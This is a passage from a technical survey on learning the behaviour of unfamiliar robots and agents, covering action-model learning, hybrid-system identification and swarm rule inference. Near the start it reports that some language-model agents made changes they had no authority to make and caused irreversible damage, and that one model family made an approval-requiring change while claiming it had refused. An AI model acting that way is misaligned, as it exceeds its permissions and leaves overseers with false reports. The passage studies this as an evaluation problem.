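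Better agents will make this problem harder. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine language models repeatedly on 20 office tasks, such as managing customer-service records, and checked the database after each run for damage that the agent could not undo or had no authority to cause. Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind the SayCan agent, caused damage on seven of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did so on only one, in 5 of 32 runs. A single test of that task would miss the damage 84 percent of the time. Twenty-five runs would almost certainly catch it, but they would usually miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs. Khurdi's agents worked with software, so their failure rates do not carry over to robots.

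Khurdi also found that one family of models made a change that required approval while stating that it had refused. A grader who read only the transcript would have counted those runs as safe. PCML would avoid this mistake because it compares the state before and after each attempt and does not rely on the agent's account.

### Seeing the state, resetting it and describing it

PCML needs the state to make that comparison. In the experiments, it took the positions of objects from the simulator's own record, so it could establish that the SayCan agent had picked up the tower even when the agent's vision software had confused the blocks. In a real kitchen, PCML would depend on cameras, and it has no way to discount a misread image. It would record the error as something the robot did, and the false result would stay in both of its models because they must allow everything in the data.

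The learner also has to return the agent to the same starting state 25 times per query. A policy can include up to 20 capabilities, so a single query may involve 500 attempts. If each attempt took a minute, the query would take a physical robot more than eight hours, not counting the time to put the blocks back.

Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, relax both requirements, though for a simpler kind of model. Their method, OHCAM, learns the effects of commands whose names it already has, such as "wipe the plate with the sponge". It can learn that wiping with a dirty sponge makes a plate worse, and that wiping knocks any soda can off the plate. It continues from whatever state the last command left, and chooses commands for which its leading hypotheses predict different results.

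OHCAM tolerates misread images because a wrong prediction counts against a hypothesis without eliminating it. Each hypothesis gets a weight of

αᵏ × εᵐ

where k is the number of conditions in the hypothesis, m is the number of predictions it has got wrong, and α and ε are numbers between 0 and 1. Take α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 for illustration. One hypothesis is that wiping always cleans the plate, and another is that it does so only if the sponge is clean. Before any tests, the simpler hypothesis has twice the weight of the other. If a wipe with a dirty sponge then leaves the plate stained, the weights become 0.1 and 0.5, and the second hypothesis leads by five to one. If the camera had misread the plate, further wipes with a dirty sponge could reverse the order.

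Jewett and colleagues tested OHCAM on a physical Kinova arm that viewed the table through a camera. Perception and movement together had an error rate of about 5 percent. After 250 actions on each of two sets of tasks, OHCAM's models solved all ten tasks with magnetic blocks and all five with plates and sponges. Models without conditions solved 20 percent of the first set and 40 percent of the second. The sets are small, but the results are evidence that a learner can choose its own experiments on real hardware and cope with some bad data.

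However, OHCAM could not replace PCML without changes for a robot like the SayCan agent. Each OHCAM hypothesis predicts a single result with certainty, so OHCAM has to treat any variation as noise. That works for an arm that nearly always does what its commands specify, but if an agent stacks the block 6 percent of the time and lifts the tower 40 percent of the time, its owner mostly needs to know how often each result occurs.

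Both methods also depend on a vocabulary that someone else supplies, and a poor one can make a predictable robot look random. In MiniGrid, the abstraction function records only which quarter of the grid the agent and the key are in. If the agent always succeeded from one spot in a quarter and always failed from another, the learner would report a probability that depends on how often each spot came up during testing. The same could happen with the SayCan agent, whose vision software makes more mistakes when blocks are close together. If the vocabulary has no term for distance, the 6 percent success rate is an average over trials with blocks close together and trials with blocks far apart. An owner who always spread the blocks out might see a much higher rate.

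*SkillWrapper (2025)* addresses this problem with a method that invents its own predicates for a robot's black-box skills, using large pretrained models that can interpret images. It starts with no predicates from a person, and its experiments include both real robots and simulations. It looks for the predicates that a planning program needs to combine the skills reliably. A method like this could add "the blocks are far apart" to the vocabulary if that determined whether a skill works. But its purpose is to help a robot make plans, and a distinction that doesn't affect the plan, such as whether the robot scratches the table on the way, may still matter to the table's owner.

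## Robots that switch between modes and why they are hard to identify

The methods in the last two sections describe the world with true-or-false statements. They can record that a mug went from the counter to the rack, but not how it moved in between. Many robots move smoothly for a while and then abruptly switch to a different law of motion, for example when a foot lands. Engineers call such a machine a hybrid system and often describe it with a hybrid automaton.

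### A hopping leg as a hybrid automaton

Summerville, Osborn and Mateas (2017), in *CHARDA*, define a hybrid automaton as a finite-state machine combined with continuous variables, which change at different rates in different states. A leg that hops on the spot makes a simple example. Suppose it is a spring with a resting length of 0.5 meters and a body on top, and y is the height of the body in meters. The automaton has these parts:

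- Modes: air and ground.
- Laws of motion: in the air, the body's upward acceleration is −9.8 m/s². On the ground the spring pushes back, and the acceleration is 400 × (0.5 − y) − 9.8. When the spring is 5 cm shorter than at rest, this gives 10.2 m/s² upward.
- Guards: the leg switches from air to ground when y falls to 0.5, and from ground to air when y rises back to 0.5.
- Resets: sudden changes in the state at the moment of a switch. This leg has none if its foot weighs nothing.

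A real foot has weight, and *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) models its landing as a collision in which its speed instantly drops to zero. A Jacobian, like the one Li and colleagues learned from video, links the foot's speed to the joint speeds, so when the foot stops, the joint speeds must jump too.

A whole robot can have many modes. *Chasing Autonomy* (2026), a paper on humanoid running, defines each mode by the robot's contacts with the ground and each guard by the height of the ground. Counted this way, a four-legged robot has 16 modes, one for each combination of feet on and off the ground, or 81 if each foot on the ground can either grip or slide. The guards depend on the floor as well as the robot, since a rug 1 cm thick raises the height at which every foot lands by 1 cm.

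### Sorting the data and fitting the laws

At the start, a learner knows neither which mode produced each measurement nor the law each mode follows. If it knew the modes, it could fit each law separately by standard methods, and if it knew the laws, it could assign each measurement to the law that predicts it best. *Learning Hybrid Dynamics via Convex Optimizations* (2025) gives this mutual dependence as the reason conventional techniques may not apply.

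Suppose a learner sends a wheeled robot commands of strength x and measures its speed y. In each mode the speed is proportional to the command, so y = wx, but the slope w is 2 on a hard floor and 1 on carpet. The learner records the points (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 4) without noting the floor. The best single line through the origin has slope

w = Σxy / Σx² = (2 + 8 + 9 + 16) / (1 + 4 + 9 + 16) = 35/30 ≈ 1.17

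This is wrong for both floors. It predicts a speed of 2.33 for the second point and 4.67 for the last, but the actual speed is 4 at both.

One remedy is to guess two slopes, assign each point to the closer line, refit each slope to its assigned points, and repeat. With initial guesses of 3 and 0, the learner finds the correct slopes in one round. It fails if the guesses are 3 and 1.5, because all four points are closer to the line with slope 1.5. The learner assigns them all to that line and refits its slope to 1.17, while the other line has no points and keeps its slope of 3. The hard-floor points are still closer to the refitted line, so the procedure stops there. Lauer (2015), in *On the complexity of switching linear regression*, notes that several existing methods can get stuck in this way.

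The learner could avoid bad starting guesses by trying every way to assign each point to a mode. With 20 points and two modes, there are 2^20 possible assignments, or about a million, which a computer can check quickly. But if a robot records its state 100 times a second, one second of data has about 10^30 possible assignments.

The order of the measurements makes it much easier to assign them to modes, because a robot usually stays in one mode for several samples. If the learner knows that twenty successive points contain exactly three switches, there are only 969 ways to place them. *Template-Based Piecewise Affine Regression* (2023) mentions an exact and efficient algorithm for one-dimensional problems such as time series, but says it does not extend to higher dimensions.

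### How hard the exact problem is

Researchers distinguish two versions of the problem. In switching regression, the mode can change at any time for any reason. In piecewise affine regression, the mode depends on the inputs. Flat boundaries divide the input space into regions, each with its own linear law plus a constant. The hopping leg's guard at y = 0.5 is such a boundary. Lauer proved that finding the best fit is NP-hard for switching regression, and *On the complexity of piecewise affine system identification* (Lauer, 2015) proves the same for the piecewise version. Both results hold even with only two modes. NP-hard means that an algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

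The proof for switching regression starts from a puzzle that computer scientists already knew to be hard, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Lauer turns each list into a set of measurements. For the list 1, 2, 3, every measurement has three inputs:

| Inputs | Outputs recorded |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 in one measurement, 0 in another |
| (0, 2, 0) | 2 in one measurement, 0 in another |
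| (0, 0, 3) | 3 in one measurement, 0 in another |
| (1, 2, 3) | 3, half the total of the list |

Each of the first three rows has two outputs for the same inputs, so one mode must include that row's number in full and the other must leave it out. The last row then fits only if the numbers included in one of the modes add up to half the total. Here, a mode that includes 1 and 2 but not 3 meets this condition, so two modes fit the data perfectly and the list splits evenly. A fast method for fitting two modes would therefore solve the puzzle for any list.

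Each number on the list adds an input, so the difficulty in this proof comes from the number of inputs. Lauer shows that if the number of modes n and the number of inputs d are fixed, an exact algorithm can find the best fit in time that grows only as a power of the number of measurements N. The table does not include the time needed to fit one law.

| | Switching regression | Piecewise affine regression |
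|---|---|---|
| General formula | N^(2dn(n−1)) | N^(dn(n−1)/2) |
| 2 modes, 1 input | N^4 | N |
| 2 modes, 24 inputs | N^96 | N^24 |

A four-legged robot with 12 joints has at least 24 inputs, one angle and one speed per joint. With N = 1,000 measurements, N^24 is 10^72, so the exact algorithm is useless for such a robot even though its running time is polynomial in N.

These results concern only the best possible fit in the worst case, and Lauer writes that a number of methods perform satisfactorily in practice, though without guarantees. Noise also causes some of the difficulty. Without it, any d independent measurements from one mode determine that mode's law exactly. In the wheeled robot example, d is 1, and dividing y by x gives 2, 2, 1 and 1, which sorts the points by mode. However, even a perfect fit may predict badly if the recording lacks the right information.

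### What a recording leaves out

Someone has to decide how many modes there are. If the learner can add modes freely, it can give each measurement its own law and fit everything perfectly. Lauer therefore calls the problem ill-posed unless the number is fixed, because the answer depends on how much accuracy is worth an extra mode. A common solution is to penalize complexity. The Bayesian Information Criterion, one of two penalties that Summerville and colleagues tried, scores a model as

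BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability of the data under the model. Lower scores are better. With 3,772 points, an extra parameter lowers the score only if it raises ln L by more than 4.1. A mode that appears in only a few samples may not raise ln L enough to justify its extra parameters, even if it is an important mode, such as the robot falling over.

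A recording may not contain every mode. If a robot has never walked on a wet floor, its data contain nothing about sliding, and no algorithm can learn from them how the robot moves when it slides. A learner that could choose its own tests could wet the floor to find out, but the methods for hybrid systems in this section mostly work from recordings. Summerville and colleagues list experiments as future work, both to separate modes that their program had merged and to test the guards (conditions for switching modes) that it had proposed.

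Even when the robot switches, it usually does so between two samples. A foot descending at 1 meter per second moves 1 cm between samples taken 100 times a second, so a single landing locates the floor only to within 1 cm. About twenty landings on a flat floor would narrow this to roughly a millimeter, because the samples fall at different moments before and after contact. For some switching conditions, choosing the tests works better than repeating the same one. To find the distance at which a robot stops for an obstacle, a learner can start with a range of 1 meter and repeatedly test the midpoint of the remaining range. Ten tests are enough to find the distance to within a millimeter if the robot responds the same way each time.

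Samples near a switch are also the hardest to assign to a mode. *Model selection for hybrid dynamical systems via sparse regression* (Mangan, Askham and colleagues, 2019) tested a method called Hybrid-SINDy on a simulated hopping leg. A short stretch of time may contain too few points to identify a law, so the method groups points with similar positions and velocities, even if they come from different hops. This separated samples in the air from samples on the ground, except near the height where the leg touches down. At that height the spring is at its resting length and exerts no force (in the example above, 400 × (0.5 − y) is zero when y is 0.5), so both laws predict the same acceleration.

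Hard contact causes a different problem. When a ball bounces off a stone floor, its velocity reverses within a few thousandths of a second, and a recording may contain no sample of the contact. *CHyLL* (2025) explains that such a reset can make the motion an impulse, which is hard to learn for neural networks that represent continuous functions. A small error in timing also causes a large error in velocity. A ball dropped from 1 meter hits the floor at 4.4 m/s and might leave it at 3.5 m/s. If a model predicts the bounce a hundredth of a second late, its predicted velocity will be wrong by about 8 m/s during that time, although its predicted height will be off by at most 5 cm.

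CHyLL avoids part of the difficulty by learning how the state evolves without recovering the guards or resets. This is enough to predict the motion, but it does not give an owner a rule for when the robot will switch.

### Hidden memory and hidden controllers

Two identical measurements can come from different modes. *Data driven discovery of cyber physical systems* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a thermostat that turns a heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. A learner can handle this if its rule for the next mode uses the current mode.

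Timers are harder to detect. If a floor cleaner waits five seconds after a collision before it turns, its position and speed stay the same throughout the wait, so the switch looks random to a learner that measures only those. Adding the time since the last switch to the state would solve this. But for a robot that turns left after every third collision, the learner needs a count of collisions instead, so someone has to work out which variable to add.

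Nor can a learner always separate the robot's controller from its surroundings. Suppose a robot's motor pushes in proportion to the gap between its target speed r and its actual speed v, while friction slows it in proportion to v:

dv/dt = K(r − v) − cv = Kr − (K + c)v

K is the strength of the controller, r is the target speed, and c is the friction. A robot with K = 3, r = 0.4 and c = 1 obeys dv/dt = 1.2 − 4v, and so does a robot with K = 2, r = 0.6 and c = 2. Both settle at 0.3 meters per second, and no recording of speed alone can tell them apart. Moving both to a carpet that adds the same friction would not help either. Cutting the power to the motors would distinguish them, because the second robot would slow down twice as fast while coasting. An owner who wants to know whether friction or software makes a cleaner slow down on carpet needs a test like this or a measurement of the motor's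 effort.

Yuan and colleagues constructed several different hybrid systems that produce exactly the same data. They list as an open question how to tell whether a data set is informative enough to identify the true system.

### Learning the discrete part with L*

If a learner ignores the robot's continuous motion, it can treat the robot as a machine that moves between a finite number of states, like the machines in Moore's thought experiments. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns such a machine by asking two kinds of question. In a membership question, the learner asks what the machine does after a given sequence of inputs. In an equivalence question, it asks whether its current model is correct in every case. If the model is wrong, the answer must include a sequence on which it fails.

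Suppose a floor cleaner has one button. The first press starts it vacuuming, the second makes it mop, and the third stops it. The learner can see only whether the robot is moving. It finds that the robot is still before any press and moves after one press and after two. The simplest model that fits has two states, "still" and "moving", and the robot keeps moving no matter how often someone presses the button. The learner asks whether this model is correct, and receives three presses as a counterexample, because the robot then stops. L* now compares what happens after one more press:

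| Presses so far | Moving now? | Moving after one more press? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |

One press and two presses look the same at first, but the last column shows that they lead to different states. Three presses give the same row as none, so the learner concludes the robot is back where it started. The new three-state model is correct. For a machine with n states, L* needs at most n equivalence questions.

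A learner can answer the membership questions by testing a physical robot, provided that the learner can reset the robot and the robot always responds in the same way. The learner cannot answer the equivalence question this way, because nobody can press the button in every possible sequence. It can try random sequences instead, but these can miss a rare failure, as PCML's 25 runs could. By Moore's result, no finite series of tests can answer the equivalence question unless the learner knows a limit on the number of states. Even then, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of states the model might have missed.

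L* also needs a finite list of inputs. A floor cleaner responds to its battery level and running time as well as its button, so a model that passes every button test will still be wrong when the robot returns to its charger.

### CHARDA: a game character's jumps

Summerville and colleagues designed CHARDA to recover a whole hybrid automaton from a recording, including the number of modes. They tested it on 63 seconds (3,772 frames) of play by Mario, the character in *Super Mario Bros.* Mario is not a robot, but CHARDA's result can be compared with his true automaton because someone had already worked out the game's rules from its code. The true automaton has 22 modes, some lasting only a fraction of a second.

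CHARDA first considers every way to cut the recording into segments and fits a simple law to each segment, such as constant acceleration from a given starting speed. It avoids checking every combination separately by using dynamic programming, which builds the best solution for a long recording from the best solutions for shorter ones. Then, using a penalty of the kind described above, it merges segments if one law describes them nearly as well as two.

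In the second stage, it looks for events that go along with each switch, such as a button press or a collision. It measures the association with normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(a, b) = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / [−ln p(a, b)]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that the event and the switch occur together. The result is 1 if they always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together. CHARDA gives priority to button presses and collisions, because a press can cause a jump but not the reverse. A learner that sends its own commands to a robot can use the same reasoning.

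With the better of its two penalties, CHARDA recovered 7 of Mario's 22 modes. Summerville and colleagues note that it found 7 of 8 if one ignores the differences between three kinds of jump, which depend on how fast Mario is running. But those differences affect what Mario can do. In the true automaton, the fastest jump starts at 5 pixels per frame and slows by 5/32 of a pixel per frame each frame, so Mario rises about 80 pixels. In the learned automaton, the only jump starts at no more than 4.10 and slows by at least 0.131, so he rises at most about 64 pixels. A planner using the learned model would wrongly treat a ledge at 75 pixels as out of reach. The merged jump is wrong for the same reason as the slope of 1.17, and the mistake came from the merging stage, since the segmentation had already separated starting speeds of 4 and 5.

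On recordings of aircraft that alternated between straight flight and turns, CHARDA's cutting stage alone assigned 2.75 percent of the data to the wrong mode when the pattern was regular and 4.10 percent when it was random. An earlier method that needed the number of modes in advance had error rates of 3.33 and 63.2 percent, respectively.

### IHYDE: a car with its speeds swapped

IHYDE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, finds one mode at a time. It starts with a library of candidate functions, such as constants, powers and sines, and looks for a combination that predicts as many measurements as possible:

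next state = Φw + z + noise

Φ holds the values of the candidate functions, w their weights, and z the part of the measurements the law doesn't explain. IHYDE searches for weights that make z zero for as many measurements as possible. For the wheeled robot's four points, a slope of either 2 or 1 would give two zeros, while 1.17 would give none, so this criterion avoids the compromise slope that makes an ordinary fit wrong. Finding the largest number of zeros is hard, so IHYDE uses an approximation. It then sets aside the measurements it has explained and repeats the search on the rest.

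On the thermostat, IHYDE finds the heating mode first because about two-thirds of the data come from it. The room warms at a rate of a(30 − y) and cools at a rate of ay, where y is the temperature and a depends on the insulation, so heating from 19 to 21 °C takes about twice as long as cooling back down. IHYDE then looks for the condition that best predicts each switch, and recovers the limits of 19 and 21 °C.

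The closest thing to a robot in these tests was a small self-driving car that Yuan and colleagues built in their lab. Its software used a camera to choose one speed for straights and another for curves. The researchers deliberately swapped the two speeds, so the car drove too slowly on the straights and left the track on the curves. IHYDE recovered the speed controllers from the car's data, and comparing them with the intended design revealed the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that engineers could have spotted this bug by eye. The owner of an unfamiliar car like this one would not have the intended design, but could still see from the recovered rule that the car speeds up for curves.

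The preprint, *Data-driven Discovery of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2018), gives relative errors of 0.24 percent for the car, 5.2 percent for an electronic circuit and 2.5 percent for a wind turbine test rig. It also describes IHYDE as working "without any prior knowledge". The published version drops this claim and lists what the method needs, including measurements of the full state and a suitable library of functions. When Yuan and colleagues gave IHYDE only generic functions for a simulated heart cell, it still found the switches but replaced the true laws with polynomials that had no physical meaning.

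### HyDRA: symbolic regression

*Identification of hybrid systems with dynamics-based modeling through symbolic regression* (Plambeck, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses symbolic regression instead of a fixed library. Symbolic regression builds formulas from basic operations such as addition and square roots, keeps those that fit best, and varies them over many generations. The paper's method, HyDRA, fits a formula to a short window of data and extends the window until the fit gets worse, which marks a switch. It then groups segments that one formula can describe and trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the measured variables, to choose the formula that applies.

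The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions on new data. FaMoS and HAutLearn are earlier methods that assume linear differential equations. The tanks appear twice because in one test the researchers supplied a useful term, the square root of the difference between the water levels.

| System | HyDRA | FaMoS | HAutLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 0.00005 | 1.09 | 0.63 |
| Power converter | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
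| Two water tanks, with the term | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two water tanks, without it | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

HyDRA was far better on the ball and about six times better on the converter. On the tanks without the extra term, its error was at least 60 times that of either of the other methods. Plambeck and colleagues nevertheless describe the performance on the converter and the tanks as similar.

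The result for the ball is also weaker than it looks. HyDRA correctly found that the ball obeys one law throughout, where the other methods found four modes. But the formula in the paper is

x(k) = 2x(k − 1) − x(k − 2) + 0.006 / x(k − 1)

where x(k) is the height at sample k. The first two terms only say that the ball will move as far in the next hundredth of a second as it did in the last. The third term pushes it up, and nothing in the formula stands for gravity. The error is small anyway because gravity changes the height by only about a millimeter per step (if the heights are in meters), so a test one step ahead hardly depends on it. A longer prediction would expose the problem. The definition of a hybrid system that Plambeck and colleagues use also has no resets, so it has no separate place for the bounce, and the same would be true of a foot landing.

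The decision tree has a related weakness because it chooses the mode from the current measurements. At 20 °C, it could not tell whether the thermostat's heater was on unless one of those measurements showed it.

Plambeck and colleagues also tuned HyDRA's settings for the tanks and the converter with software that compared the switches HyDRA found with the true ones, which an owner would not know. They assume that the data cover every mode. They call the converter a real-world system, but its data came from a simulation without noise. Finding and grouping the segments took about three hours for the tanks with the extra term.

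The three methods' errors are not comparable, because CHARDA's is the share of data assigned to the wrong mode, IHYDE's measures how well the fitted model reproduces the recording, and HyDRA's is a squared error on new data. It is easier to compare what someone had to supply for each method.

| Method | Most relevant test for robots | What the learner needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| CHARDA | A game character, 63 seconds | Types of law and a list of possible triggers |
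| IHYDE | A real model car | The full state and a library of functions |
| HyDRA | A simulated bouncing ball | Basic operations, the relevant variables and well-chosen settings |

### Skateboarding and grasping robots

Researchers have applied recent methods to more complicated machines, including a physical robot. Liu and colleagues trained a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints, to ride a skateboard. The robot has to switch between pushing off and gliding, which are very different motions.

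Their method, DHAL, learns the modes while the robot practices in simulation. One neural network uses recent measurements and actions to pick a mode. A separate network for each mode then predicts the next measurements and which feet will be in contact. Training needs no mode labels because it rewards accurate predictions, and picking the right mode makes predictions more accurate. Another term in the training objective favors putting most of the probability on one mode. DHAL has no explicit resets either, but it learns the change from one sample to the next, which can include a jump.

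Liu and colleagues helped the learner by setting the maximum number of modes and by supplying the true foot contacts from the simulator during training. During real rides, colored lights on the robot showed which mode the network had picked, and the researchers report that the modes matched human intuition. That match is weaker evidence than a comparison with known modes, but they point out that true mode labels are hard to obtain even in simulation.

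For robot arms, the important switches occur when the hand touches, grips or slides along an object, often where the camera cannot see. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Support-Safe Variational Hybrid Filtering for Contact-Mode and Sparse-Law Recovery*, deal with learners that rule out a possibility too early. Their method, VHyDRO, tracks many guesses about the current mode and position. A neural network proposes new guesses at each step, and if it never proposes that the hand has touched the cup, the learner cannot recover when later images show the cup moving. VHyDRO therefore draws its guesses from a mixture:

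Q_λ = (1 − λ)Q + λP

Q is the network's proposal, P is the distribution of possibilities under the learned motion model, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.1 and P gives contact a probability of 20 percent, at least 2 percent of the guesses will include contact on average, even if Q gives it zero probability. With 90 percent of the view blocked, the effective share of useful guesses rose from 4.2 to 14.1 percent on one set of tasks and from 4.6 to 15.1 percent on another.

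The mixture cannot restore a possibility that P also leaves out. The number of modes was also fixed in advance. Papamichalis and Ruane scored the modes against labels computed from recorded motion, not against measured contact forces, so a high score does not establish that the hand was touching the object. Their theorem about identifying the right mode also assumes that the robot's choice of action does not depend on the mode. A robot that grips harder once it senses contact with an object breaks this assumption, so the learner must also model the controller.

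Other recent work makes the problem easier by giving the learner part of the answer. *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory* (2026) estimates the law of each mode from one recording, but the learner is given the mode at every step, and the modes follow one another at random. A walking robot's modes don't follow one another at random, because each landing depends on the step before it. *Hybrid-time PINNs* (2026) comes closer to an owner's situation, since the learner is given neither the mode nor the switching times and must work out the number of switches. It is still given the list of modes and, for each guard, which mode it leads from and which it leads to.

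None of these methods lets an owner predict what an unfamiliar robot will do in a mode it has not yet entered. On one downhill ride, a pothole trapped the Go1's right front leg, and both hind legs lost contact with the board. The robot still jumped back on. This is good evidence that its controller works but only weak evidence that the model inside it is accurate, as with Li and colleagues' soft platform. To test the model, someone could put force sensors in the feet, send the robot over potholes it had not encountered in training, and check whether the lights change when the feet gain or lose contact.

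## Inferring the control rules of a robot swarm

In a robot swarm, each robot acts on its own, using only what its sensors detect nearby. Like a walking robot, a swarm member may switch abruptly between laws of motion, but the trigger is often another robot coming into view. The other robots rarely move the same way twice, so the learner can't expect one member to repeat a path even if its rule never changes. *Turing learning* (Li, Gauci and Groß, 2016) describes a way to find the rule that the members follow. The researchers put an extra robot into the swarm, have it try out candidate rules, and test whether its motion distinguishes it from the members.

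### One sensor bit and four wheel speeds

Their main example is a rule for aggregation, or gathering into a single cluster. Each robot is a disk 7 cm wide with two wheels and a sensor that detects whether another robot is directly ahead. A speed of 1 is full speed forward and −1 is full speed backward.

| Sensor reading | Left wheel | Right wheel | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no robot ahead) | −0.7 | −1.0 | Backs along a clockwise circle |
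| 1 (robot ahead) | 1.0 | −1.0 | Spins clockwise on the spot |

This rule brings the robots together even though they never drive forward. To identify it, the learner must find the four wheel speeds. Li and colleagues also studied a rule with six speeds, which makes robots push scattered objects into a cluster. Under that rule, each robot's sensor distinguishes between a robot, an object and nothing.

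The learner tracks each robot's position and orientation and computes how fast the robot moves and turns, but it does not receive the robot's sensor readings. Estimation-exploration, the algorithm behind Bongard's four-legged robot, would not work here because it requires known inputs.

### Models that imitate and classifiers that judge

The extra robot is a replica with the same body and sensor as the real members. It runs one candidate model at a time, each a set of four wheel speeds. A classifier is a small neural network that labels a robot genuine or fake based on its forward and turning speeds over ten seconds. The method is named after Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human.

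A model's score is the share of classifiers that it fools:

r_m(j) = (1/N) Σ_i m_ij

Here N is the number of classifiers, and m_ij is 1 if classifier i labels model j genuine and 0 if it does not. A classifier's score is the average of two success rates:

r_c(i) = ½ (specificity_i + sensitivity_i)

specificity_i = (1/K) Σ_k a_ik

sensitivity_i = (1/M) Σ_j (1 − m_ij)

K is the number of recordings of real robots, M is the number of models, and a_ik is 1 if classifier i labels recording k genuine. Specificity is the share of these recordings that the classifier labels genuine, and sensitivity is the share of models that it identifies as models.

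Averaging the two rates matters because real robots outnumber the replica. With ten real robots and one replica, a classifier that labeled everything genuine would be right 91 percent of the time, but its average would be 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

The simulations use 100 models and 100 classifiers. After each round, or generation, the program keeps the best 50 of each and makes 50 new ones of each by randomly changing the survivors. As the classifiers get better at detecting fakes, only models closer to the real rule can pass as real. Li and colleagues first proposed the idea in 2013. Ian Goodfellow and others arrived at it independently in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images.

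### Results in simulation

For aggregation, Li and colleagues simulated ten real robots and one replica, and ran the learning process 30 times for 1,000 generations each. The two speeds for an empty view were off by 0.01 on average, while those for when another robot was ahead were off by 0.07 and 0.06, probably because a robot had nothing ahead of it 91.2 percent of the time, so the recordings contained much less evidence about the other case. Learning the first pair of speeds took about 50 generations, and learning the second took about 200. In the clustering task, which used four real robots, one replica and ten objects, the mean errors ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 and were again largest for the rarest sensor reading.

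Small errors in each robot's rule can greatly change what the swarm does. To check for this, Li and colleagues loaded each of the 30 aggregation models onto 50 simulated robots and measured how spread out the robots were after 400 seconds. None of the models produced a spread significantly different from that of the original rule. For clustering, they measured the spread of the objects, and 26 of 30 models showed no significant difference.

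These figures are corrected for running 30 tests, which makes each difference harder to detect. Li's doctoral thesis on the method, *Automated Reverse Engineering of Agent Behaviors* (2016), also gives the uncorrected counts, 26 of 30 for aggregation and 24 of 30 for clustering. If all 30 models were perfect copies, chance alone would make only one or two look different. The models are close to the original rules, but the tests do not establish that they are equivalent.

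The method also worked on rules not designed for a purpose. Li and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of four wheel speeds at random and ran the learner once on each. The average error was below 0.05 in more than 89 percent of the runs but above 0.1 in 43 runs. An investigator who did not know the true rule might not realize that a run had gone wrong.

### Why least squares finds the wrong rule

The usual way to fit a model is least squares, which picks the model whose output has the smallest squared difference from the recording. Li and colleagues proved that this method fails when the learner does not know what each robot senses.

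The reason is easiest to see with the left wheel alone. Let Y be a real robot's left wheel speed at some moment and X the speed of the model's left wheel at the same moment. The two robots are in different places, so one may have a robot ahead while the other does not. If their sensor readings are independent, the expected squared error is

E[(X − Y)²] = Var(Y) + E[(X − μ)²]

where μ is the average of Y and Var(Y) is its variance. The model has no influence on the first term. The second is zero only if the model always drives at the average speed, whatever its sensor detects:

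μ = 0.912 × (−0.7) + 0.088 × 1.0 ≈ −0.55

A model that ignores its sensor and always drives at −0.55 has an expected error of 0.23. The correct rule has an expected error of 0.46, exactly twice as much, because the simulated robot's switching adds as much variance as the real robot's. Fitting by least squares therefore favors the model that doesn't respond to its neighbors. The slope of 1.17 fitted to the wheeled robot was the same kind of compromise.

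This agrees with the paper's theorem, which considers two independent variables, each with two possible values, and assumes that the model and the robot receive each sensor reading with the same probability. Setting the derivatives of the expected error to zero gives the average for both of the model's speeds. The formula above gives the same answer without assuming equal probabilities, which is useful because a replica running a bad model may meet other robots less often. A corollary covers probabilities that change during a trial, as they would when the swarm gathers. The best-fitting speeds may then differ from the plain average, but they are still not the true speeds.

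Li and colleagues also ran the experiment. They kept the search for models but replaced the classifiers with squared error, and got about −0.54 for the left wheel's speed in both situations. The search found the correct speed for the right wheel only because that speed is −1.0 in both.

However, the theorem covers only moment-by-moment comparisons of speeds, so it does not rule out other predefined measures. A learner could count how often each speed occurs, which for the left wheel would show peaks near −0.7 and 1.0. It could also use the tracked positions to work out when a robot had another one ahead, since anyone who can build a replica already knows a good deal about the sensor. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with either alternative.

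The stronger argument for classifiers is that the learner doesn't have to guess which comparison will work. Jesus and Kuckling (2026), in *How Swarms Differ*, give evidence that this is hard to guess. They simulated six swarm behaviors and compared them using features and similarity measures from earlier research. With one combination, gathering and spreading out scored as more similar (0.86) than two versions of flocking (0.83). They also trained a program to name the behavior from the features. With each of four feature sets, it was right less than half the time, compared with 17 percent for random guessing. Each sample covered only half a second, though, which may have made the behaviors harder to tell apart.

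### Ten physical robots, then forty

Li and colleagues repeated the aggregation experiment with e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots common in research. Eight robots ran the real rule and two served as replicas, all under a camera. To save time, they used 20 models instead of 100. Each run had 100 generations and took five hours, not counting interruptions to change batteries or free stuck robots.

Over ten runs of five hours each, the mean errors in the four speeds were 0.08, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02. The researchers took the median of each speed across the runs, so the resulting rule drew on 50 hours of experiments. Its speeds were −0.65 and −0.99 when a robot's view was empty, and 0.99 and −0.99 when another robot was ahead. They loaded this rule onto 40 e-pucks, which gathered in much the same way as 40 e-pucks with the original rule.

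Li also compared the two rules in simulation, with 10 to 100 robots. The learned rule was slightly slower at every swarm size, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the ten sizes. Based on the lines Li fitted to the results, 100 robots would take 273 seconds to gather with the original rule and 304 seconds with the learned one.

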